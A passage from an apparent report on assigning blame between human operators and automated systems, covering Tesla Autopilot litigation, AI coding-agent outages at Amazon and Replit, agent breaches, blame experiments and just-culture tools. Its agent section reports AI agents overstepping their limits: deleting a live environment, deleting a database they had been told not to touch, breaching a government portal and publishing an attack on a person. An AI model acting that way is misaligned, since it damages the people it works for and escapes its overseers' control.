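| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| **Total** | | **$242.6 million** |

The jury held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, though someone who knew only the total could think it had mainly blamed Tesla. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

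In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla has asked the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief supporting the company. The plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee was misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

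The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the award. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff in another fatal Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, seek punitive damages, citing Tesla's warnings and its compliance with industry standards. Tesla also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the defendant's own share of the compensatory damages. That would be about $128 million, below the $200 million that the jury awarded.

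### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. These appear to have been the first felony charges in the United States against a driver using a widely sold partial automation system.

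A Tesla engineer testified at a preliminary hearing that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel. The records also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad had apparently done what Autopilot's monitoring checked for, but he still failed to stop at the light. This supports the NTSB's criticism that the monitoring was a poor test of attention.

Riad pleaded no contest, and a judge sentenced him to two years' probation in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, and the criminal court, unlike the jury in the Key Largo case, could not assign the company a share of the fault. Tesla's weak monitoring did not remove Riad's duty to watch for red lights.

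### What regulators concluded about Autopilot

In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of hundreds of crashes involving Autopilot. It found that Tesla monitored drivers too weakly and let them use the system in too many situations, which created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part.

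NHTSA called Tesla an outlier in the industry, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's argument in court that it had met or exceeded industry standards. However, the agency studied crashes up to 2023, and by then other manufacturers had improved their monitoring. Its comparison therefore does not establish what was normal when Tesla built McGee's car.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings through a software update. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another to find out whether the update had worked.

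The agency also thought that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to expect too much. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had accused Tesla of deceptive marketing in 2022 over that name and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla replied that it had always told customers to supervise the car. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided a halt to sales, according to a headline in Claims Journal.

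## AI agents that damage systems: blaming the user or the agent

An AI agent is software that carries out a series of actions for its user, such as running commands or logging in to websites. Tesla's drivers had to watch the road while Autopilot steered, but an agent's user often does not watch each step. When agents have damaged or broken into computer systems, some explanations have blamed the user, as when Amazon attributed an outage involving its own coding agent to "user error". Others describe an agent that acted on its own, and leave out everyone who built it, gave it access or set it to work.

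### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost its Cost Explorer service for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Customers use the service to track their spending. Engineers had let a coding agent called Kiro make changes to the system, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the service ran. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion in its public reply, as TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out.

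Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. The engineers in this case had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have. A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", and that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

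Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were "user error, not AI error" and that AI tools were involved by coincidence. It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In a public rebuttal on 20 February, Amazon blamed a "misconfigured role", a set of permissions that someone had set up wrongly. It added that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It also denied that a second incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

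### How well "user error" explains the outage

Amazon's argument about the permissions is reasonable. An engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand or with an ordinary script, and tighter access would have prevented the outage whichever tool the engineer used. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at another company, told TechTarget that, "AI or not", nobody should have that much access to a live system without peer review.

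But this is a poor reason to call the outage a user error. If the engineer had more access than Amazon expected, somebody else may have assigned it before the engineer started using Kiro. Amazon did not say who had configured the role. The argument about other tools shows that the outage required those permissions, but the outage may also have required Kiro's choice to delete the environment. An engineer working by hand might have used the same access to make a small repair.

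Amazon's statements also leave unclear whether Kiro requested approval before it acted. AWS told CRN that users configure which actions Kiro can take, according to *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. An engineer who read and approved a request to delete a live system would have made a serious mistake, while one who had let Kiro act without approval would also have taken a risk but might not have expected the deletion. Amazon had encouraged its staff to rely on such tools, setting a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

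*Incident 1442* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists "AI" as the main cause, the opposite of Amazon's answer. An automated classifier assigned that label, though the entry also names AWS as an alleged developer and deployer of the system.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of working harder to defend the reputation of AI than that of its own engineers. Quinn, a cloud-costs consultant and frequent critic of AWS, says he cannot recall the company demanding corrections to reports of an ordinary outage. His complaint is close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to protect the tool. However, neither Amazon nor the Financial Times named the engineer, who avoided the kind of public blame that fell on the Uber safety driver.

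### Whether more approval would help

After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In March 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a further rule in Amazon's retail business, whose website had suffered several outages. A briefing note by senior vice-president Dave Treadwell said that junior and mid-level engineers needed more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. The note listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards among the contributing factors.

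Amazon denies introducing such a rule. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need this approval (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). According to the Financial Times, someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from an internal document before the meeting; the newspaper had seen both versions (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The deletion does not prove that the original wording was right, since an early draft can contain errors.

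Amazon said that only one of the retail outages involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when the advice came from an AI tool. But it also conceded that its systems had let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have". This is a better explanation than the one for the Kiro outage, because Amazon identified something other than the engineer that it can fix.

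A second reviewer could have prevented the December outage if they had seen the planned deletion in time to object. Peer review was already normal practice at AWS, so requiring it was a sensible response. Review is less useful if agents produce changes faster than people can read them. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The survey came from SonarSource, which benefits from such worries because it sells code-checking software. Quinn objects that Amazon was asking for more human review while laying off thousands of people.

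A reviewer who lacks the time or information to catch a mistake can still be blamed for approving it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column first published in the Financial Times, cites Amazon's reported rule and warns that people who make the final decision can end up in Elish's moral crumple zone. A company can also cite human review in its defence. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, describe a lawsuit alleging that the insurer UnitedHealth used a tool, nH Predict, to deny care that doctors had approved, even though it knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. Even if they did, the question remains how often they disagreed with the tool.

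*The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 72% of a panel of 29 experts agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The article accompanying the survey advised organisations to name a human accountable for every decision, but also to govern the whole system, including the developers and the company deploying the agent. An organisation can name someone by filling in a form, but governing the whole system takes far more work, so the named employee may become the only person who answers for the agent.

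Restricting what an agent can delete has an advantage over requiring a reviewer's approval, because it works even when the reviewer is tired or trusts the tool too much. Approval still makes sense for changes that engineers sometimes need to make and a program cannot easily classify as safe or dangerous.

### Replit accepts fault

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said that the deletion should never have been possible. The company then began separating customers' development databases from their live ones.

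Replit changed its product to protect other customers who let the experimental tool work on live data, rather than blaming Lemkin for taking that risk. His case differs somewhat from Amazon's, because he had forbidden the action, whereas Amazon's engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. Replit also had a commercial reason to apologise, since blaming a well-known customer for the product's failure would have made it hard to sell.

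### When the agent gets the blame

In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In a Guardian article reposted on Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin objects to blaming the agent. He compares the breach with failures at the telephone companies Telstra and Optus that left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number. Nobody blamed the companies' computers for them. He recalls that "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse in the 1960s, until people learned to look for bad data or badly written programs.

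Quiggin argues that when an agent does damage, either the person who instructed it or the company that made it was at fault. If nobody can tell which, he would make them jointly and severally liable. The victim of a $100,000 loss could then recover the full amount from either one, and the two would have to divide it between themselves. This protects the victim when each defendant blames the other. But it could be harsh on someone who typed an innocent request, because a court could order that person to pay for a fault entirely in the software. Quiggin also leaves out other possible contributors, such as a business that installs another company's agent and decides what it can access.

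He calls it naive to constrain agents with "guardrails", because he thinks an agent will treat limits as obstacles to its task. He would instead remove abilities such as logging in with passwords or making payments. This also limits the agent, so he is arguing for stricter limits.

Meta, by contrast, attributed a breach during a test to a contractor's misconfiguration. This explanation still involves a human, but it raises the same question as Amazon's misconfigured role. Even if the contractor simply made a mistake, Meta would still need to explain who had checked the setup before the test began.

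Individuals blame agents too. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* describes an agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming library. The agent's owner anonymously told Shambaugh that it had acted on its own with little oversight. The article calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering". Even if nobody told the agent to write the post, its owner had chosen to let it publish without supervision.

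California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else shares the fault. A company sued over damage done by its agent can therefore still argue that the user was partly at fault.

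Describing an agent's behaviour as unexpected or unauthorised can be reasonable. If nobody asked for a break-in, attributing it only to "user error" hides a hazard that could recur with other users. Investigators need to know what the agent did, what it could access and whether earlier tests had shown similar behaviour. But the description becomes misleading if the inquiry looks no further than the agent.

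### Hilbert's five layers of human choice

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing an agent's action back through the human choices behind it. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* lists the five layers in his paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The table applies them to the Kiro outage, using the employees' account.

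| Layer | Human choices | The Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the developers want the system to achieve | Not known |
| Training and alignment | The data, design and feedback that shape its behaviour | Not known |
| Deployment | Where it runs, with what permissions and safeguards | Kiro had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve its changes |
| Use | The instructions people give it | Engineers let Kiro make changes without intervening |
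| Ongoing care | How people monitor it and respond to failures | AWS added peer review and training after the outage |

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility under existing law. Making one of these decisions does not by itself make someone liable. A user who deliberately bypasses reasonable safeguards is in a different position from one who uses the system normally.

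In the Kiro case, all five layers probably belong to Amazon, which made the agent, ran it on its own systems and employed the engineers. An outsider therefore learns little from the label "user error" about whether Amazon was responsible, though the label could matter a great deal to the engineer. It would also matter to a customer who had the same accident with Kiro, because the "user" would then be someone at another company.

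*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) sets out the same approach and grades each choice by how specifically the person intended the resulting output. It also claims that the chain of human intention would break only if a system could rewrite its own objective and replace everything it had inherited from people, and that until then the chain is "only more or less attenuated".

This answers the claim that no human was involved, but it does not settle how much blame each person deserves. A very weak link may not justify holding anyone liable. Grading blame by intention could also shift it back towards the operator, because a user's instruction is usually more specific than a developer's choice of training data. Hilbert's question about foreseeable harm helps correct this. Although an engineer who asks for a repair does not intend a deletion, the people who set the agent's permissions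 can foresee that it might one day delete something.

Hilbert acknowledges four practical problems:

- Several companies may have shaped one system, so it can be hard to separate their contributions. He points to US law on toxic waste, under which one polluter can sometimes have to pay for an entire clean-up.
- Victims cannot easily get evidence from inside a company's system. He suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, the company should have to show that it took adequate care.
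- Systems change after release, and somebody may later remove a safeguard. The inquiry must therefore cover those later decisions as well as the original developer's.
- Lawsuits take years, while agents operate quickly and at a large scale. He wants governments to have more technical expertise and closer links between testing and enforcement.

The second proposal addresses the problem that arose with Tesla's crash data, where the manufacturer controlled much of the evidence about its own product. But a court using the framework today would have to work without most of the proposed measures.

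Tracing may also fail for practical reasons. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that divides a task among thousands of subagents, so no human can easily reconstruct its decisions. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, he and two colleagues propose classifying AI systems by their risk and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them, much as medieval English law distinguished owned dogs from wild foxes and wolves. An owner would be responsible for the harm even if nobody could explain every step behind it. This works well when one company builds, runs and uses the agent, as Amazon did with Kiro. If a customer runs an agent that another company built, a court would still have to decide which company is the owner.

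## Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines

The real cases cannot show whether people blame operators too readily, because each operator behaved differently and nobody knows the correct amount of blame. In an experiment, researchers can describe the same crash, change only who made the mistake, and compare how people assign blame. These experiments partly confirm the pattern in the cases. People tend to blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake, but they blame it heavily when it alone is at fault.

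### When the driver, the car or both make a mistake

Awad and Levine (2020) gave people in the United States short descriptions of a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. The pairing of a machine driver with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot.

In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, so only the backup made a mistake. In the other, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to swerve, so both made mistakes. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, on scales from 0 to 100.

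The first study had 786 participants. When only the backup driver made a mistake, participants gave it between 81 and 87 points, whether it was a human or a machine. The table shows the average ratings when both drivers made a mistake, from the preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

| Main driver and backup | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup |
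|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human and machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine and human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine and machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The humans received about the same blame whether their partner was a human or a machine, but the machines received 10 to 15 points less when their partner was human. This differs somewhat from Elish's moral crumple zone, because participants rated each driver on a separate scale and the blame they took off the machine did not have to go to anyone. A jury that must divide 100% of the fault would have to assign that blame to another party.

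The gap in blame between human and machine was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, but it varied widely in later ones. It was 3.6 points in a study where the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. The preprint had reported no reliable gap in that study, but the published analysis left out ratings of the car's programmer. When 375 people read the story as a realistic news article, the gap was 10.7 points. It was only 2.6 points when 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population read the same articles.

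Awad and Levine stress that the human received more blame in 33 of 40 demographic groups in that last sample. But a difference of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for their prediction that "juries will be biased to absolve the car manufacturer", since participants in the representative sample still gave the machine about 66 points.

A gap in blame is not necessarily a mistake, either, because someone could reasonably think that only people can deserve moral blame. But that would not explain all of the results, since some participants rated the manufacturer instead of the car and gave it ratings similar to the car's.

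### Drivers with little chance to react

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame a driver less when automation has made the driver less able to respond. They recruited 250 people and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. In every scenario, a car drove itself well for a long time, then encountered an unfamiliar situation and prompted the driver to take over immediately. The driver didn't, and the car crashed. The scenario had five versions, in which the driver had been paying full attention, choosing a podcast, reading news articles, daydreaming briefly, or daydreaming deeply.

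Participants held the driver mainly responsible. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and they thought that less aware drivers were less able to take control. But they made almost no allowance for this when they assigned responsibility. For a 10-point drop in a driver's perceived ability, the model's 99% confidence interval for the change in responsibility runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.7.

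Participants also blamed the daydreaming drivers about as much as those who had chosen to use the car's entertainment system. Blaming someone who decides to read the news is reasonable, because that decision made them unable to react. Equal blame is harder to justify for a wandering mind, which is a common effect of monotonous supervision. The participants may have been uninformed rather than harsh, since nobody told them this and most had little or no experience of driving such cars.

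The wording may also have hidden some differences. In the article's list of scenarios, the deep and brief daydreams both last "a few seconds". Participants rated only the driver's ability, while the researchers judged, based on earlier studies of attention, that drivers could not reasonably have avoided these crashes.

### Blame in teams of humans and AI

In another set of experiments, reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants were told about a two-member lending team at a bank that had done something wrong, such as discriminating against loan applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Across four studies with about 1,800 participants in total, people gave the human member 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. They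 did so even when they imagined being that human.

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as less free to make its own choices, and that this accounted for the effect. In the car experiments, by contrast, a machine partner barely changed the human's rating. This may be because those drivers had clearly made a mistake and their ratings were already near the top of the scale, while the bank employees' part in the harm was unclear. All four studies by Nyilasy and colleagues concerned bank lending, and the team did not register its plans in advance, so other researchers should repeat the work before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

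Operators' own sense of responsibility seems to depend more on whether they had a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions each time, but for some of them the software disabled all but four, two or one of the actions. The researchers made the drone crash in the last emergency whatever anyone chose.

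People with only one available action felt less responsible than the rest, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The people with one action also made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the software always left the correct action available. Participants could reject every available action, but they did so in at most 50 of 2,800 decisions.

This suggests that a company could make its operators feel responsible by offering them a second option, even a useless one. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". However, they measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. If Beckers and colleagues' results apply to this kind of work, an operator with no real choice could feel blameless and still get most of the blame.

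### Ambulance crews and doctors

In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. They asked who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed, and specified that nobody aboard would need to use the steering wheel or pedals.

| Most responsible | Normal driving | Emergency driving |
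|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

The 18 people who named the crew both times assigned it about 85% of the responsibility on average. They were blaming people in their own job, so self-interest does not explain the answer. They may have been thinking of a crew's professional duty to its patient rather than its control over the vehicle. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. The survey covered a single station, and only one respondent had ever used a highly automated vehicle service, so it is weak evidence about emergency workers in general.

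*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites US experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable if the doctors had rejected an AI's recommendation. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports that 21 of 65 radiologists surveyed were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the tool. Such concern may not change what doctors do, but a doctor who accepts doubtful advice to avoid a lawsuit is no longer a check on the AI's mistakes.

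### Studies in which people blame the machine more

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) presents a scenario in which a user asked an AI system to make money and the system hacked into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI higher than the user on blame, on causing the loss and on being able to foresee it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi report that Li and colleagues found people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car was automated than when a human was driving.

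Other comparisons produced the opposite result or showed no difference. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), people blamed a robot less than a human or a group of humans for the same harm. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes research in which people blamed AI and human decision-makers about equally for bail decisions.

Differences between the tasks explain some of this conflict. The user in the hacking story had made an innocent request, so only the AI had done anything wrong. Awad and Levine's participants also blamed a machine heavily when it made the only mistake. They gave machines lower ratings when a human had also failed, as in the Uber crash and most of the Autopilot cases.

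*Blaming Humans and Machines* reports that people blame highly autonomous systems more than systems that humans supervise. In Awad and Levine's second study, people gave a fully automated car about 76 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian, but about 60 when it had a human backup. They still gave about 33 points to the person riding in the fully automated car, who had no part in driving it.

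Some researchers compare blame for an automated car's crash with blame for a human driver's crash, while others ask how a human and a machine should share the blame for one crash. A person could think an automated car deserves more blame than an ordinary driver would, and still put most of the blame on the human who was supposed to be watching it.

How people divide blame also depends on whom they can blame. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault in cases of harm from generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. The jurors could blame the victim, the AI, its user or the company that deployed it, and 36% of them gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

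The AI's share of the blame often went to the victim or the user instead of the company. This happened in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. The range is too wide for a useful estimate of the effect's size, but the experiment shows how a court could unintentionally shift blame towards an operator. Real jurors cannot assign fault to software, so those who blame it must choose a person or a company instead.

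### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Operators can also receive more blame because the people judging them know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read about a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Participants told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but they could not ignore it.

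Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, who had all the information the decision-maker had. The students rated the thinking as worse and the decision-maker as less competent when the result was bad. Those who were asked said the outcome should not affect their ratings.

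Experts show the same bias. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had been harmed. Each case had two versions that were identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings of "appropriate" care fell by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points.

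A more severe injury is a good reason to pay the patient more, but it does not make the anaesthetist's earlier decisions any worse. This distinction matters for operators because the most thorough inquiries usually follow the accidents with the worst outcomes.

Outcome bias may not apply to machines as it does to people. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, people blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it did not. The difference was only just statistically significant in one condition and not significant in the other. If it is real, a serious accident would widen the gap between how much people blame the operator and how much they blame the machine.

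### Applying the results to investigators, prosecutors and juries

Participants in these experiments read a short story and answer within minutes, much as a newspaper reader might react to the first report of a crash. The results are therefore most useful as evidence about early public opinion. This evidence is limited too, because real readers also see emotional details and other people's opinions, as Awad and Levine acknowledge.

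Jurors are ordinary people too, but they hear witnesses from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other. The Florida jury that put most of the fault on the Tesla driver had heard strong evidence against him, so its verdict cannot confirm a general bias in favour of machines. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals. That could offset some of the leniency towards machines, although the same jurors were suspicious of injured people who sued.

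The anaesthetists are the closest comparison to trained investigators. Their judgments show that expertise does not remove outcome bias, but they were reviewing short case summaries. An NTSB team spends a year or more with recorded data and has colleagues who can challenge its reasoning. None of the experiments tested whether such investigators blame machines less than they blame humans.

None of these experiments tested prosecutors. A prosecutor's choice of defendant can reflect the law as much as any bias, since software cannot be charged and a company's criminal guilt is often harder to prove than an individual's. The decision to charge Rafaela Vasquez but not Uber is consistent with either explanation.

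## Judging an operator's action: local rationality and the substitution test

Even experts judge the same decision more harshly after a bad outcome, so investigators need methods that limit the influence of hindsight. One method is to reconstruct the situation as the operator experienced it and explain why the action made sense at the time. It is based on the principle of local rationality, that people act sensibly given their own knowledge, goals and attention. Another method, the substitution test, compares the operator with similarly qualified people.

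### Reconstructing what the operator saw

Local rationality goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people reason within limits and without complete information, which he called bounded rationality. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook apply the idea to people who run complex systems. Operators use what they know to pursue their goals, but they notice only part of the available information and know only part of what matters. They may also fail to recall something they know when they need it, like the airline pilots who could describe an autopilot's modes only after the simulator session. Their goals can also conflict. An action can therefore be rational in this sense even if it is wrong or violates procedures.

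Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, turned the principle into a procedure in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*. The investigator sets out the events in order, divides them into episodes and works out what the operator could see and hear in each. The investigator then establishes what the operator was trying to achieve, what held their attention and what knowledge they were using. The investigator explains the action in general terms, such as mode confusion, only after completing these steps.

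The operators at Three Mile Island shut off the pumps because their instruments had led them to believe there was too much water. Given that belief, the decision was sensible, even though it sounds absurd to anyone who knows about the leak. This explanation shows what to fix, which "operator error" does not.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't fully explain an operator's actions. French investigators could explain why the Air France pilot first pulled the nose up, but not why he kept doing it. Operators who survive cannot always explain their actions either, because people misremember what they knew before an event. Recorded data is useful for checking their accounts. In the Uber case, data from the car's tablet contradicted Rafaela Vasquez's claim that she had been using it just before the crash.

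### The substitution test and Reason's decision tree

In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning ruled that in some highly skilled jobs, a single failure to meet the required standard could justify dismissal. The psychologist James Reason objects in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that everyone makes mistakes, so an employer who applied this rule consistently would eventually dismiss every pilot and control-room operator.

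Reason prefers Neil Johnston's substitution test. The investigator imagines someone from the same field, with comparable qualifications and experience, in the operator's place, and asks whether that person would probably have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how those involved perceived them. If not, Johnston argues, blame serves only "to obscure systemic deficiencies and to blame one of the victims".

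Woods and Cook describe a case from 1796 that shows what can happen without such a test. The astronomer Maskelyne fired his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations did not match. The astronomer Bessel later found wide differences between observers in general. They had to combine the sound of a pendulum clock with the sight of a star crossing a hairline in the telescope, and a new assistant would have had the same difficulty.

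Reason places the test near the end of a decision tree for grading how blameworthy an unsafe act is. The investigator takes each act separately and asks these questions in order:

1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, the act was sabotage or some other deliberate harm.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? If so, a medical reason for taking it makes the act less blameworthy.
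3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? If so, the violation may be reckless, provided that the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. If they were not, the system induced the violation.
4. Would a comparable person have made the same error? If not, the investigator looks for problems with the operator's training, selection or experience. An error that stems from such problems is largely blameless, but without them it may be negligent.
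5. Does an operator who passes the substitution test have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests that the person needs training or a different job.

Reason illustrates the second question with a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975. The co-pilot misheard an instruction to level off at 7,500 feet and set the autopilot to 5,000, about 300 feet below the airfield. The plane came out of the cloud just over 200 feet above the ground, and the captain acted in time to prevent a crash. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason considers taking them wrong, but less blameworthy than recreational drug use.

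Failing the substitution test does not always make an operator blameworthy. A technician wired a signal box incorrectly, which contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained colleague would not have done the work as he did, but the technician was largely self-taught and had picked up bad habits without adequate supervision. The official inquiry found him hardworking and highly motivated, and Reason attributes the error to the system.

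Reason thinks perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. He bases this on experience and gives no count, so the figure deserves the same caution as the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes.

### How British employers use the test

In 2018, England's National Health Service adapted Reason's work for hospital managers in *A just culture guide*. Managers first asked about deliberate harm, which is rarely the explanation, and then about the person's health. Next came a "foresight test", which covered whether accepted procedures existed, whether they were workable and in routine use, and whether the person had knowingly departed from them. The substitution test came fourth and mitigating circumstances last.

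NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) has replaced the guide and puts the substitution test first. Managers may use the tool only if an inquiry into the wider system has raised concerns about an individual. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must apply it together. If comparable staff would have acted the same way, NHS England tells managers to return to the wider inquiry unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. If comparable staff would have acted differently, or if this is unclear, managers check whether the person had normal supervision and the same training as colleagues. They must also consider the person's background, including differences in how other countries train staff.

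Other British organisations ask similar questions. Network Rail's *A guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* puts the substitution test third, after deliberate harm and foresight and before personal history. The NMC, the UK's nursing regulator, advises employers in *Promote a culture of openness and learning* that if a comparable person would have acted the same way, there are probably wider issues to address.

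The order of the questions can affect the result. Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones while driving, so an investigator using Reason's tree would class her phone use as a possible reckless violation before reaching the substitution test. An employer following the newer NHS order would first ask whether other Uber operators did the same. Uber could not have answered reliably, because it had checked too few of its cabin videos and kept no count of them.

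### The Volvo test-track study

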